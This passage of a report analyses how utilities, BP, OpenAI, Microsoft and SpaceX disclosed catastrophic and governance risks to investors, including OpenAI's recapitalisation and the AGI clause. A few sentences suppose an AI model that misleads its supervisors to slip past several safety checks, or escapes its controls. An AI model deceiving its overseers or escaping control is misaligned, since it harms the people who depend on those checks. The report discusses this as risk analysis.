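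The bankruptcy also limited what the shareholders could win. US law ranks a shareholder's claim for securities fraud no higher than the shares themselves, so creditors, including fire victims, come first. Investors misled by a prospectus can therefore recover the least from the company when the disaster is large enough to bankrupt it. They can still sue the directors and underwriters, but few individuals could pay claims of that size.

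In 2019 California created something like the nuclear pool, a fund of about $21 billion to pay wildfire claims, financed half by utilities' shareholders and half by customers. The law also limits how much a utility must repay the fund, provided that the utility holds a state safety certificate and did not act with wilful disregard for safety. Since then PG&E, like Constellation, has been able to tell investors about a pool and a limit on what it might owe.

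### BP before and after Deepwater Horizon

BP published its 2009 annual report a few weeks before the Deepwater Horizon accident. It warned that oil or other hazardous material could escape from its sites and cause injury, death, environmental damage and legal liability. On drilling, it warned mostly of financial risks, such as wells going over budget or being delayed or abandoned after equipment failures. It did not estimate the possible cost of a deepwater blowout. BP was more specific about insurance, explaining that it bought little from outside insurers and preferred to bear losses as they arose.

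On 20 April 2010 an explosion destroyed Deepwater Horizon, a rig that BP was leasing in the Gulf of Mexico. Eleven people died, and oil flowed from the well for 87 days.

BP filed three reports with the SEC over the next two weeks that put the leak at about 5,000 barrels a day. According to the SEC (2012), BP had at least five calculations or sets of data pointing to a much higher rate when it filed the first two, and some of its internal data suggested the flow could be as high as 146,000 barrels a day. Its executives publicly defended the lower figure and dismissed outside estimates as scaremongering. In August a group of government and academic experts estimated the rate at 52,700 to 62,200 barrels a day, but BP never corrected its filings.

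The flow rate mattered to investors because the company's liability depended on how much oil spilled. In its complaint, as quoted by NYU Law, the SEC tied the flow rate to "the resulting liability for the oil spill". Federal water-pollution law allowed penalties of up to $4,300 a barrel for gross negligence. The maximum penalty for each day of the leak was therefore $21.5 million at 5,000 barrels a day and about $227 million at 52,700.

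BP settled with the SEC in November 2012 for $525 million, then the third-largest penalty the agency had imposed. The settlement was part of a $4.5 billion agreement with the US government in which BP also pleaded guilty to 14 criminal charges, according to ThinkAdvisor's *BP to Pay $4.5 Billion in Gulf Spill; SEC Levies Huge Penalty* (2012). BP (2012) expected the agreement to add about $3.85 billion to the $38.1 billion it had already charged against its income. The SEC's case covered only statements made after the explosion.

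Private investors sued BP over its earlier safety statements. After an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 workers in 2005, BP had promised a new safety system across its operations. Investors alleged that the system did not cover rigs owned by contractors, such as Deepwater Horizon. A judge let some of these claims proceed but would not let people who had bought shares before the spill sue as a group, and an appeals court agreed in 2015. These investors argued that they had lost money when a risk that BP had understated came true. This argument applied only to investors who would not have bought shares had they known the real risk, and the court would have had to decide that for each investor. People who bought after the Deepwater Horizon explosion could sue together because they claimed that false statements had inflated the price for everyone. BP paid them $175 million in 2016.

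That ruling would also make it harder to sue an AI lab under Rule 10b-5 for playing down the chance of a catastrophe in its annual reports. It matters less for an IPO prospectus, since Section 11 sets its own formula for damages and rarely requires buyers to prove they relied on the misleading statement.

### How specific the warnings were

| Company and report | Probability | Size of loss | Insurance | Harm to outsiders |
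|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constellation Energy, 2025 | None | Legal limit of $16.3 billion, own share about $3.5 billion | $500 million per site, then the pool | Loss of life, property damage |
| Oklo, 2025 | None | None | Gaps described, no amount | Off-site damage, as a source of liability |
| PG&E, 2016 | None | $750 million for one past fire | Warned that cover might fall short | Fire, in a list of hazards |
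| PG&E, 2018 | Its equipment "probable" cause of the Camp Fire | More than $30 billion | About $1.4 billion for the Camp Fire | Deaths and destroyed buildings, counted |
| BP, 2009 | None | None | Little, by choice | Injury, loss of life, environmental damage |
| BP, 2010 | Spill had happened | Charge of $40.9 billion | Little, by choice | The deaths and the spill |

None of the companies gave investors the probability of a future disaster. Constellation gave the size of one only because a statute supplies the figure, while PG&E and BP gave figures after their disasters had happened. All of them were more willing to discuss insurance, perhaps because a policy limit is a fact and can't turn out to be a bad forecast. They also wrote more plainly about deaths than the large technology companies do about AI. Everybody knows that power lines start fires, so a utility gains little by avoiding the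 word "deaths".

The legal trouble came from definite statements, namely BP's estimate of 5,000 barrels a day, which turned out to be wrong, and PG&E's assurances about its trees, which investors called false. The SEC did not penalize BP for its vague paragraph about escaping oil. A lawyer who studied these cases would probably advise an AI lab to describe the danger in broad terms and to be careful with any claim about its safeguards.

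### How far the comparison holds for AI

The nuclear industry had no accident record either in 1957. Engineers later estimated the risk of an accident from how often each part of a reactor fails. If a pump and its backup each fail once in 100 attempts, both fail together once in 10,000, as long as the failures are independent. At Fukushima, the main and backup power failures were not independent, because an earthquake cut off the plant's outside power supply and the tsunami it caused flooded most of the backup generators less than an hour later.

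An AI lab cannot yet do even the first step with confidence. It can measure how often a model refuses a dangerous request in a test, but an attacker who finds a way past the refusals may use the same method to get past the filters behind them. A model that had learned to mislead its supervisors might get past several checks at once. The labs do record lesser incidents, which are worth disclosing, but PG&E's history shows that small accidents can be poor predictors of large ones. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2019 that PG&E's equipment had started more than 1,500 fires in three and a half years. Hardly any were disasters, yet the company eventually faced $30 billion in liabilities, 40 times what it had set aside for the Butte fire.

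No US law caps what a frontier lab would owe after a catastrophe, so a lab cannot give investors a maximum like Constellation's $16.3 billion. Congress could pass such a cap, which would give investors a figure for the lab's maximum liability but would not measure the danger. The lab might also end up paying more than the cap. In 2010, federal law generally limited an offshore operator's liability for economic damage to $75 million on top of clean-up costs, but BP gave up that protection under heavy political pressure.

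Shareholders' losses are also capped, because they cannot lose more than they invested. Suppose a lab is worth $500 billion. A disaster that causes $600 billion of damage and one that causes $60 trillion would both leave its shares worthless, so a warning that investors could lose everything covers both. The balancing test in *Basic v. Levinson* weighs an event's magnitude for the investor, which stops growing once the company is bankrupt. The rest of the harm falls on the victims or the state. PG&E's wildfire victims had to accept about half of their $13.5 billion settlement in the company's shares. The worst outcomes that some AI researchers fear might leave no court or claimant, so a risk factor about liability would not cover them.

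Other parts of these disclosures would work for AI without any change in the law. A lab can say plainly that its product could kill people who never used it, and that a rival's accident could lead to regulation of the whole industry. It can also state how much insurance it has. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though one source put the amount much lower. Even the higher figure is less than Constellation carries for a single site, and no industry pool backs it. Anthropic's prospectus includes a warning about insurance.

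Insurers' reluctance is informative because they lose money if they misjudge a risk. Constellation's $500 million in coverage is the most that private insurers offer. As Congress required, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission reported in 2021 on the availability of that insurance and the state of knowledge about nuclear safety. Investors in AI labs have no comparable public account of what insurers will cover.

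A lab could easily repeat BP's mistake. In the first days after a model escapes its controls or helps with an attack, investors will ask how many systems it reached. The lab may have several internal estimates, most of them uncertain, and good commercial reasons to publish the lowest. The SEC could bring a case over the published estimate without settling any scientific dispute about AI, because the lab's own records would show what it knew.

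## OpenAI's warnings that investors may see no return

PG&E's shareholders lost most of their money after its power lines started fires. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, warned its early investors that they could lose theirs if its board chose to put the company's mission ahead of their returns. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity.

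### The capped-profit company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, which can take donations but cannot sell shares. By 2019 it wanted billions of dollars for computing power, so it created a for-profit arm, OpenAI LP, which it called a "capped-profit" company. Each investor agreed on a maximum return in advance, and anything above it belonged to the nonprofit (OpenAI, 2019). First-round investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in.

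TechCrunch pointed out at the time that the cap on a $10 million investment would take effect only after $1 billion in returns. If that investor's share of the profits had reached $1.5 billion, the nonprofit would have received the $500 million above the cap. OpenAI negotiated later caps with each investor separately. According to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, chief executive Sam Altman said in 2021 that the cap was in "single digits now".

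The lower cap could greatly reduce an investor's expected return. Suppose an investor thought OpenAI had a 10% chance of succeeding and would otherwise be worthless. With a cap of 100 times the investment, the average payout could be as much as ten times the stake. With a cap of eight times, it could be at most 0.8 times the stake, an average loss however valuable OpenAI became. Anyone who accepted the lower cap in the hope of profit must have put the chance of success above one in eight, or expected OpenAI to loosen the cap later.

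The nonprofit's board controlled the company. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote on decisions, including payouts, where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Investors and employees signed agreements stating that the company's duty to the OpenAI Charter, its published principles, came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". OpenAI also said it was willing to merge with another organisation that shared its values, even if investors got nothing, to avoid a race that would make safety hard to prioritise.

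In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. Investors had little legal protection, and Fortune (2023) found no sign of a clause in their agreements covering the loss of a key person. Altman returned within days, after pressure from staff and investors. The paperwork had described the investors' legal position accurately, but they had more influence than it suggested.

### The investor notice

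heise online's *Investments are donations* reports that OpenAI later put its warning to investors in a box on its website. OpenAI told them that they might lose their capital and "not see any return", and that they would be wise to view the investment "in the spirit of a donation". It explained that nobody could know "what role money will play in a post-AGI world". TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* traces these words to the for-profit company's operating agreement, the contract that sets out its owners' rights.

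A similar box opens the April 2023 agreement of Aestas, LLC (2023), a company through which staff held stakes in OpenAI. Under its terms, the mission came before any obligation to make a profit, and OpenAI could spend all its cash flow on research without owing the members anything.

Most of the notice would have suited any start-up, since its investors can lose everything. The ranking of mission above profit was specific to OpenAI. The remark about money after AGI was stranger, because it described a risk that arises if the company succeeds. Investors cannot insure against that risk or offset it with other shares, which would be worth no more than OpenAI's if money lost its use.

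### Why a private sale allowed such bluntness

OpenAI was selling privately, and the Securities Act exempts sales that involve no public offering from registration. In *SEC v. Ralston Purina* (1953), the Supreme Court held that the exemption depends on whether buyers can fend for themselves without a registration statement. Private companies therefore sell mainly to institutions and wealthy individuals. When they sell only to such buyers, SEC rules require no risk factors, SEC staff do not review the documents, and Section 11 liability does not apply because there is no registration statement.

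Rule 10b-5 forbids fraud even in private sales, so a harsh warning was useful to OpenAI. A buyer who had signed a page comparing the investment to a donation would struggle to convince a court that OpenAI had promised a profit. The warning also did OpenAI little harm, because these buyers could study the company and bargain over terms. Investors who put in $6.6 billion in late 2024 negotiated away part of the risk they had been warned about. The Fletcher School reports that their money would become debt unless OpenAI converted to a structure without profit caps.

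People who buy shares on an exchange cannot do this. They sign no agreement with the company, so any rule that ranks the mission above their returns has to come from the law or from the company's certificate of incorporation, which binds every shareholder. The Securities Act voids any term in which buyers waive its protections, so a sentence about donations would not excuse a false statement elsewhere in the prospectus.

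OpenAI could still print that sentence, but it would have to add which decisions might cost shareholders money and who would make them. The warning would also be hard to reconcile with the company's forecasts. OpenAI has told private investors that it expects revenue of $105 billion in 2027, according to Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*. In an IPO, such a forecast would have no statutory protection.

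Aestas's agreement shows how carefully OpenAI stayed private. It voided any transfer that would force the company to register its securities, take it above 2,000 holders of record or create a public market in the stakes. But it has since become easier for the public to invest in OpenAI. OpenAI (2026) raised $122 billion in March at a valuation of $852 billion, including over $3 billion from individuals who bought through banks. It also announced that several exchange-traded funds managed by ARK Invest would hold its shares. Anyone with a brokerage account can buy such a fund and gain an indirect stake in OpenAI without receiving an OpenAI prospectus.

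### The 2025 recapitalisation

OpenAI at first proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, could object because she represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits incorporated there, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. California's, Rob Bonta, could object because he supervises charitable assets in his state. After they intervened, OpenAI (2025) announced in May that the nonprofit would stay in control.

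The company completed the change on 28 October 2025. The business became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public benefit. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and received a 26% stake, then worth about $130 billion (Taylor, 2025, *Built to benefit everyone*; OpenAI, *Our structure*). Microsoft held about 27%, and staff and other investors held the remaining 47%. The caps on returns ended, and every holder now owns ordinary stock.

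The Foundation gave up its claim to everything above the caps. If OpenAI's value rises from $500 billion to $1 trillion and nobody's percentage changes, the Foundation now gains $130 billion. Under the old terms, it would have gained all $500 billion if every investor had already reached the cap, and much less if few had. In partial exchange, it received a warrant, which is a right to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. If OpenAI issued no new shares, that rise would value the company at more than $5 trillion.

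Jennings and Bonta attached conditions, which OpenAI accepted in a memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025) and in commitments to Delaware. The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, through a special class of stock called Class N. The Foundation must also approve any sale of the company or change to its stated mission.

The condition that matters most to investors is that, on "safety and security issues", the company's directors must consider only the mission and not shareholders' financial interests. Directors of public benefit corporations are normally required to balance the two. Under this condition, the board could not count lost revenue as a reason to sell a profitable model that might help someone build a biological weapon, but it would still weigh the cost to shareholders when deciding whether to cut prices for poor countries.

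The Foundation also has a Safety and Security Committee, which can require precautions and halt a model's release, even when the model's measured risk is within OpenAI's limits for release. A separate contract must give the committee an effective right to approve the company's safety-related actions. Its chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board and attends the company's board meetings only as an observer.

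Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that had opposed the restructuring, calls the mission-only rule the most important of 20 concessions. Some critics doubt the rule will achieve much. Robert Weissman, of the consumer group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because it had never been seen to impose its values on the business. The overlap between the boards supports his view. Every Foundation director except Kolter initially sat on the company's board too, and only one more was due to leave that board within a year. However, the 2023 board did dismiss the chief executive, but could not sustain the decision.

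Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies nonprofit governance at Tufts University, pointed out in Fortune (2026) that neither the Foundation's mission nor the company's explicitly mentions safety, which makes it hard to hold the boards accountable for it. A director could sincerely argue that an early release benefits humanity. The attorneys general partly anticipated this problem by binding the company to use the OpenAI Charter's principles, which do address safety, in carrying out the mission.

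### Which warnings still hold

| Warning before October 2025 | Position since |
|---|---|
| Investors could lose everything | Still true, as for any shareholder |
| The company may never make a profit | Still possible, but directors must now weigh shareholders' interests |
| The mission outranks profit | True on safety and security; elsewhere directors balance the two |
| Returns stop at a cap | Lapsed |
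| A nonprofit controls the company | Still true, through Class N stock |
| Money may matter less after AGI | As uncertain as before |

The second warning describes a real risk. Exame puts OpenAI's operating loss in its most recent quarter at about $13.5 billion, including pay in shares.

OpenAI's structure page no longer carries the notice about donations. It now describes the structure as making "the company's mission and commercial success advance together". The two may often advance together, but the mission-only rule exists for cases where they conflict. If a prospectus repeated the reassurance and left out the rule, buyers could sue over a misleading omission, and they would find the omitted rule in a public agreement with California.

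### The draft prospectus and its timing

On 8 June 2026, OpenAI announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1, saying it expected the news to leak. *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026) gives no listing date and warns that "it may be a while", because some of OpenAI's plans would be easier to carry out as a private company. The announcement is short because SEC Rule 135 allows a company to give only limited notice of an offering if the notice is not to count as an offer to sell. OpenAI must publish the filing at least 15 days before its investor roadshow begins.

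OpenAI's stated and reported reasons for delaying its IPO have varied. In late June, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) reported that Altman was holding out for a $1 trillion valuation. In September Altman ruled out 2026, telling *Fortune* that "given everything happening with safety", it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public" (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*). By 1 December the company was working towards the first half of 2027, according to Exame. It was also struggling to complete a private round of up to $20 billion, after seeking $30 billion at a higher valuation in September. *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, a *Wall Street Journal* article carried in Hindustan Times, put its annualised revenue at $50 billion at the end of November, nearly 20% below its internal outlook for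 the quarter. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the delay is due to safety and how much to the market.

### The mission risks OpenAI would have to describe

In early 2026, OpenAI gave prospective investors a document that resembled a prospectus, with a long section on risks. CNBC, which saw the document, reported warnings about OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft, an estimated $665 billion of spending commitments on computing power through 2030, and at least 14 lawsuits that blame its products for suicides or other harm. The document also listed OpenAI's public benefit structure under the Foundation as a risk. CNBC mentioned no warning about catastrophic misuse or loss of control, though the document may have contained one.

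A public prospectus would have to explain that structural risk in detail. Shareholders would not elect the board, and the Foundation could block a takeover even if every other shareholder wanted to accept the price. The safety committee could hold back a finished product. At November's rate of sales, a three-month halt to products that bring in a fifth of revenue would cost $2.5 billion in revenue, not counting losses from customers who moved to a rival.

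Most directors would owe duties to both the Foundation and the company, and California requires them to take annual training on that conflict. The Foundation may also use the company's staff, models and research without paying, as far as its mission reasonably requires, and the Foundation's board settles any disagreement about what is reasonable. Bonta's agreement not to object depends on the accuracy of what OpenAI told him, and he must receive 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control or mission. So a prospectus would need to warn that a state official could challenge decisions that shareholders favour.

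In July 2026 EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labour and philanthropic organisations, described in Fortune (2026) its letter asking the SEC to make OpenAI disclose each of its governance risks. The coalition says OpenAI would be the first charity of its legal type to take a company it controls public. If so, OpenAI's lawyers have no earlier prospectus to copy. But they have the signed agreements, so they can describe the governance risks much more exactly than the dangers of the models.

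However, the Foundation controls appointments only while it holds the Class N stock, and its board decides whether to give that stock up. OpenAI would therefore have to warn buyers that the mission may override their interests, and warn those who invest because of the mission that the protections for it could weaken.

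## The AGI clause in the OpenAI–Microsoft agreement

OpenAI's private investors accepted that its mission might cost them their returns. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest commercial partner, supplied money and computing power in return for the right to sell OpenAI's models and collect part of its revenue. Under the AGI clause, some of these rights would end if OpenAI reached AGI, so declaring that AGI existed would have moved value from Microsoft's shareholders to OpenAI's. The companies rewrote the clause several times and had removed most of it by the end of April 2026.

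### From "pre-AGI technologies" to a profit target

In July 2019, when Microsoft first invested, OpenAI announced that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" to pay for computing power. AGI was outside the deal. The software developer Simon Willison traces the later wording in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026). OpenAI's Charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". That definition is clear enough for a mission statement, but a contract also needs to specify who measures the work and how much of it counts as "most".

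Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*, its board held that power. It is less clear what Microsoft would have lost. Willison writes that Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would have become void, but the 2019 wording suggests that Microsoft might have kept the older models and lost only the AGI system and its successors. Even that would have hurt Microsoft, because it sells access to the newest models.

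A 2023 agreement added a financial test. The technology news site The Information reported in December 2024 that AGI would count as achieved under the contract only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. This protected Microsoft as an investor, because OpenAI could not declare AGI until it had a system capable of generating all the profits those investors were due. It protected Microsoft's licence less well, because a system may be able to earn $100 billion long before it has earned anything. OpenAI could therefore have argued that a loss-making product already met the test.

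### The expert panel of October 2025

Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI early. Windows Central recounts claims that OpenAI considered doing so based on a coding agent that outperformed an advanced human programmer. In October 2025, as OpenAI recapitalised, the companies signed an agreement that left the declaration to OpenAI but required an independent expert panel to verify it.

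According to OpenAI's (2025) summary of the terms, Microsoft's rights to models and products would last through 2032 whatever the panel found, and would cover models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". Its rights to research, meaning the confidential methods used to develop models, would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft would still keep its rights to model architecture, weights and the code that runs the models.

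Verification would also end the revenue share, Microsoft's exclusive licence and the exclusive right of Azure, its cloud service, to offer OpenAI's models to developers through an API (the interface that lets other software call a model). Microsoft also gained the right to pursue AGI without OpenAI. If it built AGI with OpenAI's technology, limits on the system's computing power applied only until AGI was declared.

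The companies did not announce who would sit on the panel, what criteria it would use or what AGI meant, as The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* pointed out. The 2023 test depended on a cap on early investors' profits, which the recapitalisation abolished, so the companies must have either kept the old dollar figure or written a new test. In a joint statement on 27 February 2026 (OpenAI, 2026), they said the contractual definition "remains the same" but did not reveal it.

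### The April 2026 amendment

The companies announced new terms on 27 April 2026. According to OpenAI (2026), Microsoft keeps its licence to models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can sell all its products on any cloud. OpenAI will go on paying Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, whatever its technology achieves, but the total is now capped. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) explains that, in exchange for giving up exclusivity, Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of revenue on the OpenAI products it resells. The Information, citing one source, put the cap at $38 billion, a figure Reuters could not verify (*OpenAI, Microsoft agree to cap revenue-sharing at $38 billion, The Information reports*, 2026).

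The AGI clause no longer affects the revenue share or the licence to models and products, which now has a fixed end date. Willison and the analysis firm Directions on Microsoft (2026) both concluded that the clause was gone, but the companies did not mention the panel or research rights in their April announcement. If the October terms still govern those rights, a verified AGI declaration could cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's research methods before 2030.

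| | 2019 | 2023, as reported | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI declares, panel verifies | Irrelevant to licence and payments |
| Definition of AGI | Contract unpublished; Charter's wording public | Ability to generate about $100 billion in profits | Unpublished | Unpublished, if one remains |
| Model and product rights | Exclude AGI | Exclude AGI | Through 2032, AGI included | Through 2032 |
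| Research rights | Unpublished | Unpublished | End on verification or in 2030 | Not mentioned |
| Revenue share | Unpublished | Effect of AGI unconfirmed | Ends on verification | Through 2030, capped |
| Exclusivity | Microsoft "preferred partner" | Ends with AGI | Ends on verification | Already over |

### What each company told its investors

OpenAI's private investors knew more about the clause than Microsoft's public shareholders did. The Information took the $100 billion figure from documents that OpenAI had given its investors, and Microsoft's shareholders could read it in the press the year after the companies signed the agreement.

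Microsoft included the AGI terms in an SEC filing on 29 October 2025 by attaching its blog post about the new agreement to a Form 8-K, which companies use to announce important events (Microsoft (2025)). It filed under Regulation FD, a rule that stops companies from informing favoured investors first. The filing came one day after Microsoft announced that it had negotiated away the worst effects of an AGI declaration, and it gave shareholders a clear account of what a declaration would end.

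Microsoft renegotiated its agreement with OpenAI in October 2025 and April 2026. In its July 2026 annual report, it tells investors that it extended the partnership on both occasions, holds rights to OpenAI's intellectual property and will continue to receive revenue-sharing payments. That passage omits the cap on the payments and the loss of exclusivity. Elsewhere Microsoft says it believes its research and product development "are not materially dependent on any single license". In a risk factor on acquisitions and alliances, it names OpenAI and warns that an arrangement that fails to anticipate a party's changing interests may lead to "early termination or renegotiation".

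None of these passages mentions AGI. By July 2026 that omission was easy to defend, because little of the clause was left. It matters more in the earlier reports. Microsoft called OpenAI "our strategic partner" in the AI passage of its *Risk Factors* for the year to June 2025, when the 2023 terms still applied. That phrase gives no indication that OpenAI could end part of the arrangement by its own decision.

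After *Macquarie*, shareholders could not have sued over this silence alone. Describing the licence without mentioning the event that could end it might have been a half-truth, but shareholders would still have struggled to show a loss, because OpenAI never declared AGI under the contract.

### Why the clause is hard to disclose

The two chief executives did not agree on what AGI was. Altman called it "not a super useful term" in August 2025, two months before the companies made the revenue share depend on it, and in February Microsoft's Satya Nadella had been dismissive of companies declaring their own AGI milestones, as The Decoder recounts. A Microsoft lawyer drafting a risk factor would have had to describe an event that neither side could define publicly.

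OpenAI also had the power to declare AGI and stood to gain from doing so. The expert panel reduced this conflict of interest but did not remove it, because the two companies were to appoint the experts and had opposite interests in the verdict.

Microsoft could not forecast the date either, and it had reasons not to try. If it had told investors that AGI was likely by 2028, OpenAI could have cited that forecast against it in a dispute over whether AGI had arrived. If it had said AGI was far off, it would have weakened its own case for spending so much on AI. The full contract was also confidential, and SEC rules let companies withhold some contract terms.

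Microsoft could have disclosed the clause even though the probability and cost of an AGI declaration were hard to estimate. Constellation Energy cannot predict a meltdown, but it tells shareholders who would pay for one. Microsoft could have said in two sentences that its rights to OpenAI's technology did not extend to AGI and that OpenAI would decide when AGI had arrived.

### What a declaration would have cost

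Suppose OpenAI had declared AGI in late April 2026 and everyone who needed to agree had done so. OpenAI reportedly pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue, though neither company has confirmed this, according to *Microsoft generó u$s10.000 millones con OpenAI en un trimestre* in the Argentine newspaper Ámbito. AI Magazine's *OpenAI Caps Microsoft Revenue Share at US$38bn in New Deal* gives an estimate that the $38 billion cap will save OpenAI $97 billion through 2030. Without the cap, OpenAI would therefore have paid about $135 billion, which at 20% implies revenue of about $675 billion.

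| Terms | Payments with no declaration | Payments after a declaration | Microsoft's rights after a declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $135 billion | None, if the share ended with the licence | No AGI models; older ones uncertain |
| October 2025 | $135 billion | Only sums already owed | Models and products through 2032; research rights end |
| April 2026 | $38 billion | $38 billion | Models and products through 2032; research rights unclear |

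Under the 2025 terms, and probably the 2023 terms, an AGI declaration would have moved about $135 billion from Microsoft to OpenAI. Microsoft would have recovered roughly $36 billion of that through its 27% stake in OpenAI. Under the 2023 terms, Microsoft would also have lost rights to the newest models. That may have been the larger loss, but no published figure measures it. Under today's terms, a declaration would not change the payments.

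Microsoft gave up a lot for this certainty. One simple case is that the panel would either have verified AGI at once or not before 2031. The payments Microsoft could expect without a cap would then have fallen to $38 billion only if the chance of immediate verification was about 72%, because 28% of $135 billion is $38 billion. Microsoft probably did not think verification was that likely. It may have valued the other concessions highly or doubted OpenAI's growth forecasts. If OpenAI's revenue stayed at the annual rate of $50 billion that it reached in November 2026, 20% would come to $40 billion over the four years from 2027 to 2030, about as much as the cap allows.

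The change also makes OpenAI's prospectus easier to write, because the company can now give buyers a maximum figure for these payments. The Information's view, as reported by Reuters, is that the cap could help OpenAI's pitch to investors as it prepares to go public. Under the October terms, OpenAI would have had to explain that the payments could stop after its own management declared AGI, and readers might have taken any executive's remark about AGI as a negotiating move with Microsoft.

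### Was the clause material to Microsoft's shareholders?

According to Ámbito, Microsoft earned $24.1 billion from its agreements with OpenAI in the year to June 2026, about 7% of its revenue. In the following quarter the share was almost 11%. Corden (2026), in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*, reports an analysis that attributes about 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue to OpenAI. These figures overstate what depended on the clause, because they include cloud computing that OpenAI buys from Microsoft. OpenAI would still need computing power after AGI, and in their October summary the companies did not link its $250 billion commitment to buy Azure services to the panel's verdict.

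The revenue share alone is a better measure. At the November 2026 rate, it would be about $10 billion a year. Microsoft spends little to earn that money, so it is fairer to compare it with operating income, which was $155.2 billion in the year to June 2026. The revenue share would equal about 6% of that, enough for a reasonable investor to want to know that another company could stop the payments. Microsoft's conduct supports the same view. It negotiated with OpenAI for almost a year before the October agreement, and OpenAI's power to declare AGI was one of the terms it got changed.

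The payments were much smaller while OpenAI could still decide alone that it had reached AGI. Ámbito cites leaked documents showing that Microsoft received $865.8 million in net revenue-share payments in the first nine months of 2025, or about $1.2 billion a year, which was less than 1% of Microsoft's operating income. OpenAI was losing money, so a claim that its systems could generate $100 billion in profit would have been hard to defend in court. It also depended on Microsoft's data centres, which gave it a strong reason to settle any dispute. The reported $100 billion test had been public since December 2024, so it was arguably part of the "total mix" of information.

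The balancing test in *Basic v. Levinson* can support either answer on whether the clause was material. A $135 billion loss would have been less than 4% of the $3.6 trillion market value of Microsoft's publicly held shares at the end of 2025. With a one-in-ten chance of a declaration, the expected loss is below 0.4%, and it would not recur, unlike the yearly risk of a catastrophe. That calculation excludes the loss of access to OpenAI's models. Microsoft had built OpenAI's technology into its office software and cloud services, and before October 2025 it had no published right to the systems that would come after AGI. The case for materiality was therefore strongest in mid-2025, when Microsoft was still bargaining over those rights and published its annual report for the year.

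## The SpaceX prospectus and the Hong Kong filings of Zhipu and MiniMax

SpaceX became the first company to take a frontier lab through a US IPO when it sold shares to the public in June 2026. It had acquired xAI, Elon Musk's AI developer, that February, and with it the chatbot Grok and the social network X. Two Chinese developers of large models, Zhipu and MiniMax, had listed in Hong Kong five months before SpaceX's IPO.

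SpaceX submitted a confidential draft on 30 March, filed publicly on 20 May and began trading on 12 June. In April it was seeking about $75 billion at a valuation of roughly $1.75 trillion, according to The Star's *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026). Much of the pitch was about AI, which made up 93% of the $28.5 trillion market SpaceX described to investors, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Joins Battle for Control of $26.5 Trillion AI Market* (2026). The AI business also took 61% of the company's capital spending in 2025 and had an operating loss of $6.4 billion.

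### What SpaceX warns about Grok

Risk factors fill 38 of the more than 250 pages in SpaceX's prospectus and 93 of the 335 in Anthropic's, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, an Associated Press story published by Boston 25 News. The most specific AI warning in SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) concerns two Grok features, "Spicy" image generation and an "Unhinged" voice mode. SpaceX says it designed them to be less reserved, which raises the risk of explicit content, misinformation and sexual images of people who did not consent.

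Much of this had already happened. In late 2025 and early 2026, X filled with sexualised images made with Grok, some of children. xAI said in January it had added measures to block such requests, according to The Star's *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026). SpaceX tells investors that regulators and police in several countries are investigating, that it faces class actions, and that the Irish privacy regulator opened a large inquiry in February. *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* reports that by December the company had set aside $530 million for possible litigation losses, partly because of these complaints.

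SpaceX also discloses that it has lost access to "certain markets" in the past, without naming them. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok in January. The Star noted that it was unclear whether regulators could shut out all of SpaceX or only xAI. A separate risk factor in the prospectus describes how Brazil's Supreme Court froze the local assets of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, in 2024 over alleged violations by X, which SpaceX did not own at the time. A dispute about Grok could affect Starlink in the same way.

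SpaceX is much vaguer about other kinds of misuse. It warns that it may lack "insight into, or control over, the practices of third parties" who use its AI, a phrase Meta used in its annual report for 2024. Like Meta, it lists cyberattacks and activities that threaten people's safety. SpaceX says third parties have already misused its technology, but the sexualised images are the only case it describes.

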